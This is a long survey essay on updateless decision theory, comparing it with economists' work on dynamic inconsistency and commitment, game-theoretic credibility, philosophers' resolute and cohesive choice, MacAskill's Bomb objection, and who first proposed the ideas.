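LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists an early post on the problem by cousin_it and a later one on whether the problem is fair. In cousin_it's version, the agent searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and it proves that taking both boxes earns $1,000 and taking one box earns nothing. The second statement is true only because the agent never takes one box, so anything follows from supposing that it does.

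The same commenter tried to draw this problem as a tree, with one information set for each forecast the agent might discover. This gives the agent four pure strategies.

| Agent's strategy | Probability that the predictor forecasts one box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | 0 | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor forecast | *x* | $1,000,000*x* + $1,000(1 − *x*) |
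| Do the opposite of the forecast | *y* | $1,001,000*y* |

No strategy does better than "always take one box" unless *y* is above 1000/1001, though doing what the predictor forecast does equally well if *x* = 1. But the story does not determine *x* or *y*. If the agent does whatever the predictor forecasts, either forecast would be correct, and which one the predictor makes depends on how it searches for proofs. If the agent does the opposite, no forecast can be correct. The table also assumes that the predictor recognises an agent that always takes one box, although a predictor with limited computing power might not. cousin_it thinks a theory has to deal with uncertainty about logic directly, rather than use a diagram that leaves it unspecified.

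### Several updateless agents with different goals

A modeller can combine several people into one player only if they want the same thing. When their goals differ, there is no single expected payoff to maximise, and choosing a strategy in advance can make conflict worse.

Suppose two drivers are heading towards each other. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If one driver is updateless and the other will learn its strategy and respond sensibly, the updateless driver should plan to go straight whatever happens. The other driver then swerves, and the updateless driver gets 3, like the leader in a leadership game.

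If both drivers are updateless and each expects the other to respond, both plan to go straight, and both get 0. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, with a different driver swerving in each, and updateless reasoning does not select between them. A driver could avoid the crash by finding out the other's strategy and swerving if necessary. But a driver known to do this gives the other a reason to go straight.

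Copies of one agent avoid this problem because they share a goal and start from the same prior. Two separate agents may start from different priors, and neither can discover the other's without first learning something. Each also has a reason to fix its strategy before the other does. Both may therefore have less time to think, even though choosing between whole strategies is more complicated than choosing between single acts.

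Players who meet repeatedly can learn what to expect from one another. However, repeated games usually have many equilibria, including some that are bad for everyone. Learning in this way also uses the kind of information that an updateless agent tries not to depend on.

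## Whether the best plan is a reason to act when the moment comes

A person can judge a plan best in advance without binding themselves to it. They can also bind themselves to it without believing they should follow it if they were free to do otherwise. Updateless decision theory goes further and requires an agent to carry out the best plan even if it never had a chance to bind itself and now sees a better act. Economists and game theorists rank plans in advance and have studied binding in detail, but their standard theories do not recommend following the plan in that case. Some philosophers do recommend it, though they set different conditions.

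### People who foresee changing their minds

Strotz's classic paper *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955–56) is about a person who gives less weight to a pleasure the further away it is. Suppose the weights are 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.4 for the day after. The person can have a treat worth 10 tomorrow or one worth 15 the day after, and plans to take the larger one, since 15 × 0.4 is 6 and 10 × 0.5 is only 5. A day later the smaller treat counts for its full 10 and the larger one for 7.5, so the person takes the smaller one. Strotz proved that a person who reconsiders a plan will always still prefer it only if each further day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion.

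Someone who foresees the change can use precommitment, which means removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Another response is consistent planning, in which the person rejects every plan they will not carry out and chooses the best of the rest. Strotz thinks it irrational to keep to a plan that is no longer the best just because it once was.

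Economists now use the term "dynamic inconsistency" more widely. Shefrin (2025) applies it to people who procrastinate and to people who plan which risks they will accept, then change their minds as events unfold. Counterfactual mugging fits the second description, because the agent's aims stay the same and it learns only the result of the coin toss.

Suppose a person hears about that game before the predictor examines them, and knows that they would refuse to pay after heads. If they are a consistent planner, they drop "pay on heads" from the list of available plans and expect to earn nothing. Precommitment would be worth up to $450 to this person. An agent that reliably pays without being forced to gets the same $450 without having to buy a commitment device.

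### Policies that governments will not carry out

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can face this problem even if its aims never change. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds houses on a flood plain. But once the houses are there, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build the houses. Similarly, once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

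To see how this works in general, let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, and let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each. Social welfare, S, depends on all four. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ treats x₁ as fixed. A government that chooses both policies at the start also has to consider that people will base x₁ on the π₂ they expect. Its calculation therefore includes an extra term:

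(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S, including its effect through x₂)

The two calculations agree only if this term is zero. An agent that updates in counterfactual mugging leaves out a similar term.

Kydland and Prescott's main application is inflation. They assume that unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. For illustration, suppose that unemployment is 5 + ½(*e* − *x*) percent, where *x* is inflation and *e* is the inflation people expect, and that the loss to society is *x*² plus four times unemployment.

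| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 21 |

If people expect no inflation, the government does best by creating some. But people understand this, so they expect inflation of 1, and the government's best response is still 1. Everyone ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment than if the government had kept prices stable.

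Kydland and Prescott find it hard to fault a government that chooses the best policy for the current situation. They think the problem is that nothing makes later governments consider how their policies affected earlier expectations. They recommend rules simple enough for the public to notice when a government breaks them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. For example, Congress could pass laws on taxes and the money supply that take effect only after two years. This is an argument for binding governments in advance, and they do not argue that a government without such a rule should refuse to build the levees when a town already stands on a flood plain.

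### Threats that nobody would carry out

Game theorists go further and reject some plans because the player would not want to carry them out. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives an example involving blackmail. If the blackmailer makes no demand, both sides get 0. If the victim pays, the victim loses 1 and the blackmailer gains 1. If the victim refuses, the victim's secret and the blackmail both become public, and each side loses 5.

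If the blackmailer knows that the victim would refuse, the blackmailer does best to make no demand, and the victim gets 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, but game theorists usually dismiss it because the victim's threat to refuse is not credible. Faced with a demand, the victim would rather pay and lose 1 than refuse and lose 5. In the credible outcome, the blackmailer makes the demand and the victim pays. An updateless victim who expects the blackmailer to respond to their strategy would plan to refuse, and would still refuse if a demand came.

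Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, extends the demand for credibility to games with private information. It requires each player's strategy to be optimal even at points the players do not expect to reach. Halpern and Pass adapt this idea to games with imperfect recall. In their ex ante version, players choose strategies before the game and remain committed to them, much like an updateless agent, but the strategies must still be optimal at unexpected points. In games with perfect recall, such as the blackmail case, their definition agrees with the standard one, so it also rules out the victim's threat.

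Halpern and Pass also explain why a forgetful player may need to remember its plan. A player with perfect recall can work out the best plan again at each decision, and if several acts are equally good, any of them will do. In Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 2, the agent sees chance move left or right. It can stop and take 2, or continue and guess the direction after forgetting it. Suppose a correct guess earns 3 and a wrong one loses 6, whichever way chance moved. The agent has two equally good plans. It can stop if chance moves left and continue and pick right if chance moves right, or it can do the reverse. Each plan earns 2.5 on average. But an agent that continues and then forgets which plan it chose cannot tell which direction to pick. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent agent might stop in both cases and settle for 2. An updateless agent that recalculates its plan at each decision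 avoids this problem only if it always breaks ties in the same way.

### Following a plan without being forced to

Some philosophers think a decision can have authority over later action without any outside force behind it. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that a decision does not set off a mechanism that later takes over the person's body. Someone who acts on an earlier decision is still in rational control when they act, yet the decision appears to have authority over them.

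Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice applies this thought to plans with a step that, taken alone, now looks harmful. McClennen holds that following through on such a plan can still be rational. David Gauthier judges acts by the plans and dispositions they come from, and Michael Bratman has a related theory of intentions. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, notes that all three theories depend on something the agent brings from the past, such as a plan or a commitment. They therefore offer little guidance to an agent that hears about counterfactual mugging only after the coin has landed, since it never made a plan about the game.

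Meacham proposes a rule that needs no earlier plan. He begins with a problem by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10. Accepting any one piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so both CDT and EDT recommend accepting it. She therefore eats the whole apple, gains 1 and loses 10. If she could bind herself, she would take some large but finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

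Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's inability to bind herself is at fault, not the theory she follows. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, with extra options. Knowing that she would be fine with those options does not help an Eve who lacks them. Her inability to bind herself would excuse the theory if every theory led her to disaster, but some do not.

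His own example is cohesive decision theory. It considers comprehensive strategies, which give an act for every decision problem the agent might face, and rates each one by

Σ (initial probability of *w*, given the strategy) × (initial utility of *w*)

where the sum covers every possible world *w*. The agent should perform whatever act the best strategy gives for its present situation. In effect, it does what it would have bound itself to do. The theory comes in a causal and an evidential version, depending on how the agent calculates the probability of a world given a strategy. A comprehensive strategy can give different acts for different current beliefs, so the agent still makes use of what it has learned.

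Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to define an agent's "initial" beliefs as the ones it happened to have first in its life. He prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence at all, or those of an ideal person in its situation. Perhaps nobody ever held these beliefs. The table compares the main views on this point.

| View | Standpoint that ranks the plans | Does the agent need an earlier plan? | After heads in counterfactual mugging, if it made no plan |
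|---|---|---|---|
| Strotz's consistent planning | The agent's present one | No | Refuses |
| Resolute choice | The agent's own, when it made the plan | Yes | Has no plan to follow |
| Cohesive decision theory | Initial beliefs, real or ideal | No | Pays, if those beliefs link the prediction to its strategy |
| Updateless decision theory | The agent's prior | No | Pays |

The last two views are similar, but they can differ on what depends on the agent's choice. If a predictor filled the boxes in Newcomb's problem before the agent was born, a CDT agent would not bind itself to taking one box, so the causal version of Meacham's theory recommends taking both, while an updateless agent takes one. Dai's theory also covers uncertainty about mathematics, which Meacham does not discuss.

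A plan that someone has actually made can sometimes guide them more than one they only imagine. In the apple problem, each point at which Eve could stop is slightly worse than the next, so no strategy is best. Cohesive decision theory permits her to stop at some point but does not require it. McClennen's theory requires her to stop if she has already decided where.

### Whether agents that follow the plan do better

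The argument for following the best plan unbound has three premises:

1. When others can predict an agent, it does better on average if it follows the best plan than if it reconsiders.
2. It gets this benefit without a contract, a penalty or any other device.
3. It has no motive to rewrite itself as another kind of agent, while CDT and EDT agents sometimes do.

Critics have mostly targeted functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's later theory about an agent's possible outputs. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

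Whether such an agent does better depends on whom it is compared with. Schwarz imagines someone who faces ruin unless they pay a blackmailer $1, and who knows they will never be in a similar situation again. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz considers this insane, since for someone who has already received the demand, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." People in that position do far better if they pay, and refusers do better only if the comparison includes people who never received a demand. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should make the wider comparison. But the best design would then depend on the environment, which might contain someone who punishes FDT agents.

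Yudkowsky and Soares answer this last point by limiting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that they have not defined this class precisely. Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory (UDT), replies that UDT has a clear standard, the highest expected value under the agent's own prior.

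MacAskill thinks this standard gives absurd results. Suppose someone initially expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has tasted both and prefers hummus. According to MacAskill, the best choice under the prior is still avocado. Demski points out that an updateless agent uses the prior to rank strategies, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" ranks above "always choose avocado". This answers the sandwich example, because an updateless agent can respond to evidence. However, the dispute is about whether an agent that has seen heads has a reason to care about its expected payoff under the prior, and Demski's reply does not provide one.

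### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take, while the left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb there only if it predicted the agent would take the right-hand box. It left a note saying that it had predicted "right", and it makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice cannot affect its reputation or any future prediction.

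An agent whose strategy is to take the left-hand box almost always finds it empty and saves $100, but it has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. Under the prior, this is the better strategy unless avoiding such a death is worth more than $100 trillion trillion to the agent. FDT therefore recommends taking the left-hand box, even though the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill argues that this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for the basic principle that an agent who is certain what each act will lead to should choose the act with the best result.

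Demski replies that the case as described includes a chance that the predictor was wrong, which implies that events could have gone differently. He thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should also be able to say how agents come to be in it, and should judge them by how well they do across that whole process. By this standard, the agent that burns followed an excellent strategy that rarely ends badly. MacAskill is not convinced that a choice should be judged by how the agent does in worlds it knows it is not in.

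Another commenter on the critique points out that the case does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulation saw no bomb, it took the left-hand box, so a real agent that sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake. The best strategy is then to go left when there is no bomb and right when there is one, so UDT gives the common-sense answer in this version.

If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A person who cares only about their own survival might reason that if they are the simulation, they will end whatever they do, so they should take the right-hand box in case they are real. UDT cannot represent this selfishness, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world and does not mark one person in them as "me". The commenter accepts that humans plausibly have such values and that this is a problem for applying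 UDT to them, but not for designing an AI. Someone else replies that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left-hand box before looking. Both then agree that without such a commitment, it would be rational for that person to go right.

This exchange narrows the claim that people should follow the best plan even when nothing binds them to it. In Bomb, an agent that cares about its copies as much as itself weighs a harm in one place against a benefit in another. A selfish person who knows they are real has only the harm to consider, and the argument from the prior includes no benefit they currently value.

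### Doing without a device

An agent benefits from an unbound plan only if it will carry the plan out. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Strotz's consistent planner would stay at home. A defender of the theory can rightly answer that the strategy also forbids her to drink, so any harm comes from breaking it. But the recommendation is still poor advice for someone who doubts their own resolve, and Meacham counts it among the theory's counterintuitive results.

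Schwarz suggests getting the benefits another way, by changing what the agent wants. A proud person who would rather expose a blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, using ordinary CDT reasoning. Two copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate if each cares about the other as much as about itself. Schwarz would design a successful agent this way. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

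This weakens the claim that an agent must follow its plans even when nothing binds it to them if it is to do well in a predictable world. It does not settle what an agent with no pride, who cares only about its own losses, should do, because Schwarz's solution gives that agent different aims.

### Wanting to be a different kind of agent

Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending if the strategies its followers act on are among those the rule rates highest. He sets aside agents who expect to forget things, change their aims or break the rule. Even so, CDT and EDT both fail the test in some cases. CDT fails in the apple problem because a causal reasoner would rate a strategy of stopping after 100 pieces above the one it follows.

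EDT fails in a version of Newcomb's problem by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. An EDT agent knows what the boxes contain, so it takes both. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. Before looking, the same agent would rate "take one box whatever I see" far higher than taking both. Meacham treats such failures as a reason to look for another rule, though not a decisive one.

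MacAskill accepts that it can be rational to become an agent who violates CDT, but denies that this makes the agent's acts rational. He applies CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting may be the right act even if it is right to be the kind of person who cooperates. The cooperator then acts irrationally because of a disposition it was rational to have.

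Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be strange if people had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their loved ones to keep them from adopting it and doing worse. MacAskill answers that the theory one would want a daughter to follow depends on her circumstances. If he knew what was in the closed box and she did not, he would hope that she followed CDT and took both boxes.

The premise about rewriting also supports less than updateless decision theory requires. A CDT agent has a motive to become a plan-follower only to influence future predictions, and once the coin has landed heads, neither CDT nor EDT gives an agent a motive to start paying. At most, the argument shows that agents should adopt the policy early. An agent that didn't adopt it early needs some other reason to follow it now.

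### Why the driver is an easier case

The absentminded driver can follow his plan without choosing a worse act. If he assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, exiting and continuing look equally good at this one, so he can randomise as planned. He needs only the principle that when two acts seem equally good, he may choose between them as he planned. Someone who thinks a plan is never a reason to give up a better act can accept this principle. In counterfactual mugging, the agent must choose between losing $100 and losing nothing, and the plan requires the act that is worse by the same test.

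The driver's problem is harder in versions where he cannot randomise, or where he believes that his present choice also settles what he will do later, because he then has to resist abandoning the plan for an apparent gain.

A driver who gives in to the temptation to abandon his plan whenever he reaches an intersection does worse on average over the trips he actually takes. He can therefore regard the temptation as a mistake about his own interests, without giving weight to events that he knows did not happen. By contrast, the agent that refuses the mugger after heads keeps its $100, and its policy would have cost it $1,000 only if the coin had landed tails.

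## Who had the idea first, and what the second tradition added

Decades before Dai proposed updateless decision theory, game theorists were comparing strategies by their expected payoff as calculated at the start of a problem. Whether they already had the idea of updatelessness depends on whether having it means defining the standard, recommending it, proving results about it, or applying it wherever it could make a difference. By 1997 they had defined the standard and proved results about it. It is less clear that they recommended it in Dai's sense, and they applied it to a narrower range of problems.

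### What game theorists had written by 1997

Piccione and Rubinstein first circulated their article as a Tel Aviv University working paper in 1994, fifteen years before Dai's proposal. In the published version, they say that game theorists had traditionally excluded imperfect recall and that only a handful of papers had dealt with it, including Isbell's from 1957, Alpern's from 1988 and Binmore's from 1992.

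They come closest to updateless decision theory in their closing comments, where they call commitment to the best plan the normative rule. They do not say whether this is advice to a driver who is already on the road or the more modest point that a driver in the bar should bind himself if he can. After reading the replies, Piccione and Rubinstein wrote that they were "still confused about its resolution" and that decision theory and game theory "cannot give sharp answers". Dai thinks there is a sharp answer, which is to act on the best plan even if one never made it.

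The origin of the theorem that the best plan always passes the action-stage test is clearer, although several people contributed to it. Piccione and Rubinstein prove it, and thank Aumann and the economist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape that part of their article. In their note on the passenger, Aumann and colleagues cite their own article for the driver's case. Board attributes the general result to Piccione and Rubinstein.

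### Dai's post about the driver

Dai already had a version of his theory when he wrote about the driver problem on LessWrong in 2009. The theory had grown out of the paradoxes of CDT and EDT, so he probably did not get it from the driver problem. He introduced the problem as one that some readers might not know, but it was hardly obscure. He mentioned in the comments that Google Scholar listed 171 citations of Piccione and Rubinstein's article.

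Dai did not claim to have a new answer. He wrote that in problems like this one, updateless decision theory is essentially equivalent to choosing the best plan in advance. He was puzzled that Aumann and colleagues had defended a separate calculation at the intersection, which is more complicated and does not always single out the best plan. He asked why the driver should not simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and then carry it out.

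Dai guessed that this answer might have been too obvious to publish, or might have seemed wrong because it ignored the driver's beliefs about where he was. He also guessed that Aumann and colleagues might have been thinking about humans, who might find the answer too alien to put into practice, and might not have considered an AI that could change its own decision theory. Dai worked from their article because it was shorter than Piccione and Rubinstein's, and his post does not mention the remark about the normative rule.

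One reader objected that Aumann and colleagues had never abandoned the best plan and were only showing how to reason correctly at the intersection if one insists on reasoning there. Game theorists have a reason to insist, because Reinhard Selten had proposed that a plan should still look rational at each later decision. The reader also found Dai's guesses condescending, and argued that someone who believes experts have made a mistake should first contact them or publish a reply, and let them explain the mistake themselves.

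Dai answered with a passage from the article about a harder example, in which three strategies pass the action-stage test. A driver who chose the best of the three at the planning stage has no problem, and one who chose either of the others by mistake should stay with it. But a driver who chose another strategy, or none, will have "some hard thinking to do" at the intersection. Dai asked why this driver couldn't just work out the best plan and follow it, if that plan were the right guide there.

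The reader withdrew one argument based on a footnote and accepted Dai's account of what the article recommends. On that account, the driver should work out the best plan at the start and remember it. At each intersection, he finds the strategies that pass the action-stage test and uses the one that matches his plan.

Aumann and colleagues hold that the driver's earlier decision selects one strategy from those that pass the test. Dai holds that the driver does not need an earlier decision, because he can reconstruct the best plan whenever he has to act. Both views give the same answer in the original driver problem, since 2/3 is the only strategy that passes. The difference matters a great deal in counterfactual mugging, because the agent has never made a plan.

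Piccione and Rubinstein also offered two rules for the driver's beliefs about which intersection he is at, and Dai's theory had none. A comment under Dai's post conceded that updateless decision theory gives the driver the right act without calculating the probability that he is at the first intersection, and so seems unsatisfying as an account of what he should believe.

### What updateless writers said about the overlap

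When cousin_it modelled updateless decision theory with game trees in 2014, he presented the model as standard game theory. He thought a program for solving such trees would have little scientific value, because the trees were already well known. He also found it strange that not everyone accepted the driver's best strategy as the best.

In a later discussion, cousin_it divided the theory into a simple part and a general part. In the simple part, the agent has a list of possible histories and knows where it and its copies appear in each one. He considered this part complete and called it a reformulation of already well-known games. He admitted that the advice to model the whole problem as a one-player game and use the best strategy sounds trivial.

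The general part concerns agents that do not start with such a list. His example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The grid contains a computer that runs the agent's program and controls some robot arms, and it may contain other computers of different designs running the same program. The agent receives a complete description of the grid's initial state, so nothing about its world is left to chance. However, some of these grids can also run backwards, which leaves CDT without a general concept of cause to use. The agent has to find every copy of itself in the description and work out what would follow logically from each output it could give. Most of the problems here are unsolved. A game theorist who starts with a finished tree doesn't face them, because whoever drew the tree has already located the agent.

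In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proved the theorem about the best plan and the action-stage test for agents that respond only to their current observation. She noted that her analysis resembled earlier AI research on planning by agents without memory. She used the driver as an example in her post but did not mention that Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the theorem. A commenter later pointed out that the theorem was on page 19 of their article.

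Aumann and colleagues had argued that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is "no paradox or inconsistency" between them. Taylor instead used the theorem to explain what an updateless agent is doing when it acts. She concluded that the agent can be seen as following CDT with thirding, plus some method of ensuring that it has the best of the strategies that pass that test. She also noted that her model can represent Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, neither of which Piccione and Rubinstein's article discusses.

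The commenter who supplied the page number also asked why anyone should prefer the best plan to a strategy that looks better after an observation. The suggested reasons included that an updateless agent has no motive to rewrite itself, that its theory is simpler, and that it makes sense if all possible worlds are real. The commenter expected there were other good arguments to learn. Updateless writers were therefore more confident than game theorists that the plan was right, but they had not settled on a reason either.

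By 2019, Demski thought that updatelessness made real sense only in game trees with a single player and no uncertainty about logic. He suspected that outside that setting the theory was wrong in spirit as well as in detail, although he still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary facts. So he and cousin_it most trusted the part of the theory that fits a format game theorists already had.

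### One rule for several problems

According to a LessWrong page on the *absent minded driver dilemma*, the problem has no outside predictor, so any trouble the driver has is of his own making. The same is true of the other examples in Piccione and Rubinstein's article. Philosophers had been arguing about Newcomb's problem since 1969, largely in a separate literature. Dai's last guess was that Aumann and colleagues were trying to solve one case of inconsistency without having all the known cases in front of them.

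The best argument that the second tradition added something is that it recommended one rule for several decision problems. The 1997 replies contain several ways of reaching 2/3, and a theorist who looks only at the absent-minded driver has little reason to prefer one of them. Neither Gilboa's method nor that of Aumann and colleagues implies, by itself, that an agent should pay the counterfactual mugger. The rule "choose the strategy that is best under the prior" gives an answer in both cases, and also in Newcomb's problem if the agent treats the prediction as depending on its strategy. Dai and his colleagues recommended the rule because it covers all these problems, and nobody in the 1997 exchange had proposed it for that purpose.

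Some of the components were older. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested by 2005 that someone facing Newcomb's predictor might be the predictor's simulation. Game theorists had also thought about players that are programs. Piccione and Rubinstein mention research from the 1980s on machines that play repeated games, and say it can be read as a study of imperfect recall. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits source code that the other players' programs can read. Tewolde and colleagues note that this makes more cooperative outcomes possible. But Tennenholtz's players plan in the ordinary sense, choosing their programs before the game begins, while Dai's agent is already running when it has to decide what its program should do.

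The two groups were also asking different questions. Piccione and Rubinstein wanted to know how to interpret a decision tree. They say the standard model leaves open, for example, whether a driver who has changed his strategy can change it again. Someone programming an agent has to settle all such questions in the design, because the code will determine whether the agent plans, revises or randomises. Dai's algorithm went some way towards the models of players that Binmore had called for, although nobody knew how to build the mathematical intuition it relied on.

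### Whom recent papers credit

Ideas also moved from the forums to academic game theory. Under Taylor's post, Caspar Oesterheld worked out the companion result for EDT and double halving, and he later reported having a draft paper that contained it. That draft very probably led to his work with Conitzer on which choices agree with the best plan. In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues defined CDT and EDT equilibria, which are strategies that pass the two action-stage tests. They credited the work of Oesterheld and Conitzer, Piccione and Rubinstein, and Briggs, and added that a clear picture of which beliefs go with which decision theory had started to emerge "only recently".

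Game theorists could have reached the CDT version without the forums. Lambert and colleagues started from Piccione and Rubinstein's treatment of the driver as several selves and extended it to many players. In their 2026 paper on algorithms, Tewolde and colleagues trace the approach to Kuhn in 1953. The paper does not cite Dai, Taylor, Yudkowsky or Soares.

Cooper and colleagues draw on a wider range of work because they want to know when CDT can support the best plan in problems with predictors. The table shows whom these two papers credit for different ideas.

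| Idea | Who receives credit | Paper that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating one forgetful agent as several selves | Kuhn | Tewolde and colleagues |
| The best plan passes the test with CDT and thirding | Piccione and Rubinstein | Cooper and colleagues |
| Judging an act by what the agent would earlier have wanted to commit to | Gauthier and Meacham | Cooper and colleagues |
| A CDT agent may be the predictor's simulation | Aaronson, Neal, Taylor and others | Cooper and colleagues |
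| The choice affects both the act and the prediction | Yudkowsky, Soares, Levinstein and others | Cooper and colleagues |

The last two rows describe different ideas, although both can lead an agent to take one box. An agent that may be a simulation influences either the prediction or the real act, depending on which copy it is. In Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein's account, the agent influences both at once, for instance by settling a logical fact on which both depend. Of the ideas in the table, this second one owes the most to the writers around LessWrong, although Cooper and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gary Drescher. It is also the furthest from anything in the 1997 exchange.

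Computer scientists now use the names of the two decision theories as technical terms, without taking a side in the philosophical dispute. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) examines what a player gains from perfect recall. Perfect recall cannot lower a single player's best achievable payoff, since the player can ignore what it now remembers. But it can make the worst strategy that passes the CDT or EDT test arbitrarily worse. The paper concludes that both tests may be too permissive and proposes stricter versions. With one player and perfect recall, only the best plan passes the stricter tests.

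### Updatelessness as a theory of commitment

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes to avoid the argument over whether updateless choices are rational by treating them as a separate subject, called commitment theory. This subject would cover how people should bind their future selves to choices that may not be rational, leaving decision theory to cover which choices are rational.

The post's central step is to resolve now to always do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. The post applies this to Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at predicting what people will do finds someone dying in the desert. He will take them to the city only if he predicts that they will pay him $1,000 on arrival, but he can't make them pay once they are there. A person who has made the resolution may still wish to keep the money,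 and may even agree that paying is irrational. They pay because they resolved to, and the driver rescued them because he predicted that the resolution would make them pay.

The writer compares this to deciding in the evening to get up early, which can get a person out of bed the next morning even if they no longer feel like it. How well anyone could keep such a resolution is an empirical question. In a version of MacAskill's Bomb where the alternative to burning is a few hours of cleaning up glitter, the writer imagines a person who weeps, reaches for the glitter, and finally takes the bomb because they cannot bring themselves to betray their past self.

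Treating updatelessness as a theory of commitment brings the two traditions closer, since Strotz, Kydland and Prescott, and Piccione and Rubinstein all wrote about the value of commitment. On this view, the main addition of updatelessness is to extend a single resolution to problems the person has never heard of, including those with predictors. This view also leaves CDT and EDT to settle whether a prediction depends on one's choice.

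The writer calls the resolution good by definition, but a CDT agent would prefer a narrower one that leaves out predictions already made, since the agent can no longer influence them. The writer replies that nobody has been predicting people closely enough for the difference to matter. This may well be true, but then the case for the wider resolution depends on the agent's circumstances.

The writer also says that very little of the theory is original, and describes Meacham's cohesive decision theory, with its unusually early footnote on updatelessness, as the closest academic relative. They prefer a different framing to commitment theory, which they think ultimately fails. Explaining why taking the bomb is the correct choice, and not merely one a person has bound themselves to, requires dealing with questions about alternate realities and whether a choice can change the past. The writer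 thinks LessWrong's decision theorists are much closer to the truth on those questions.
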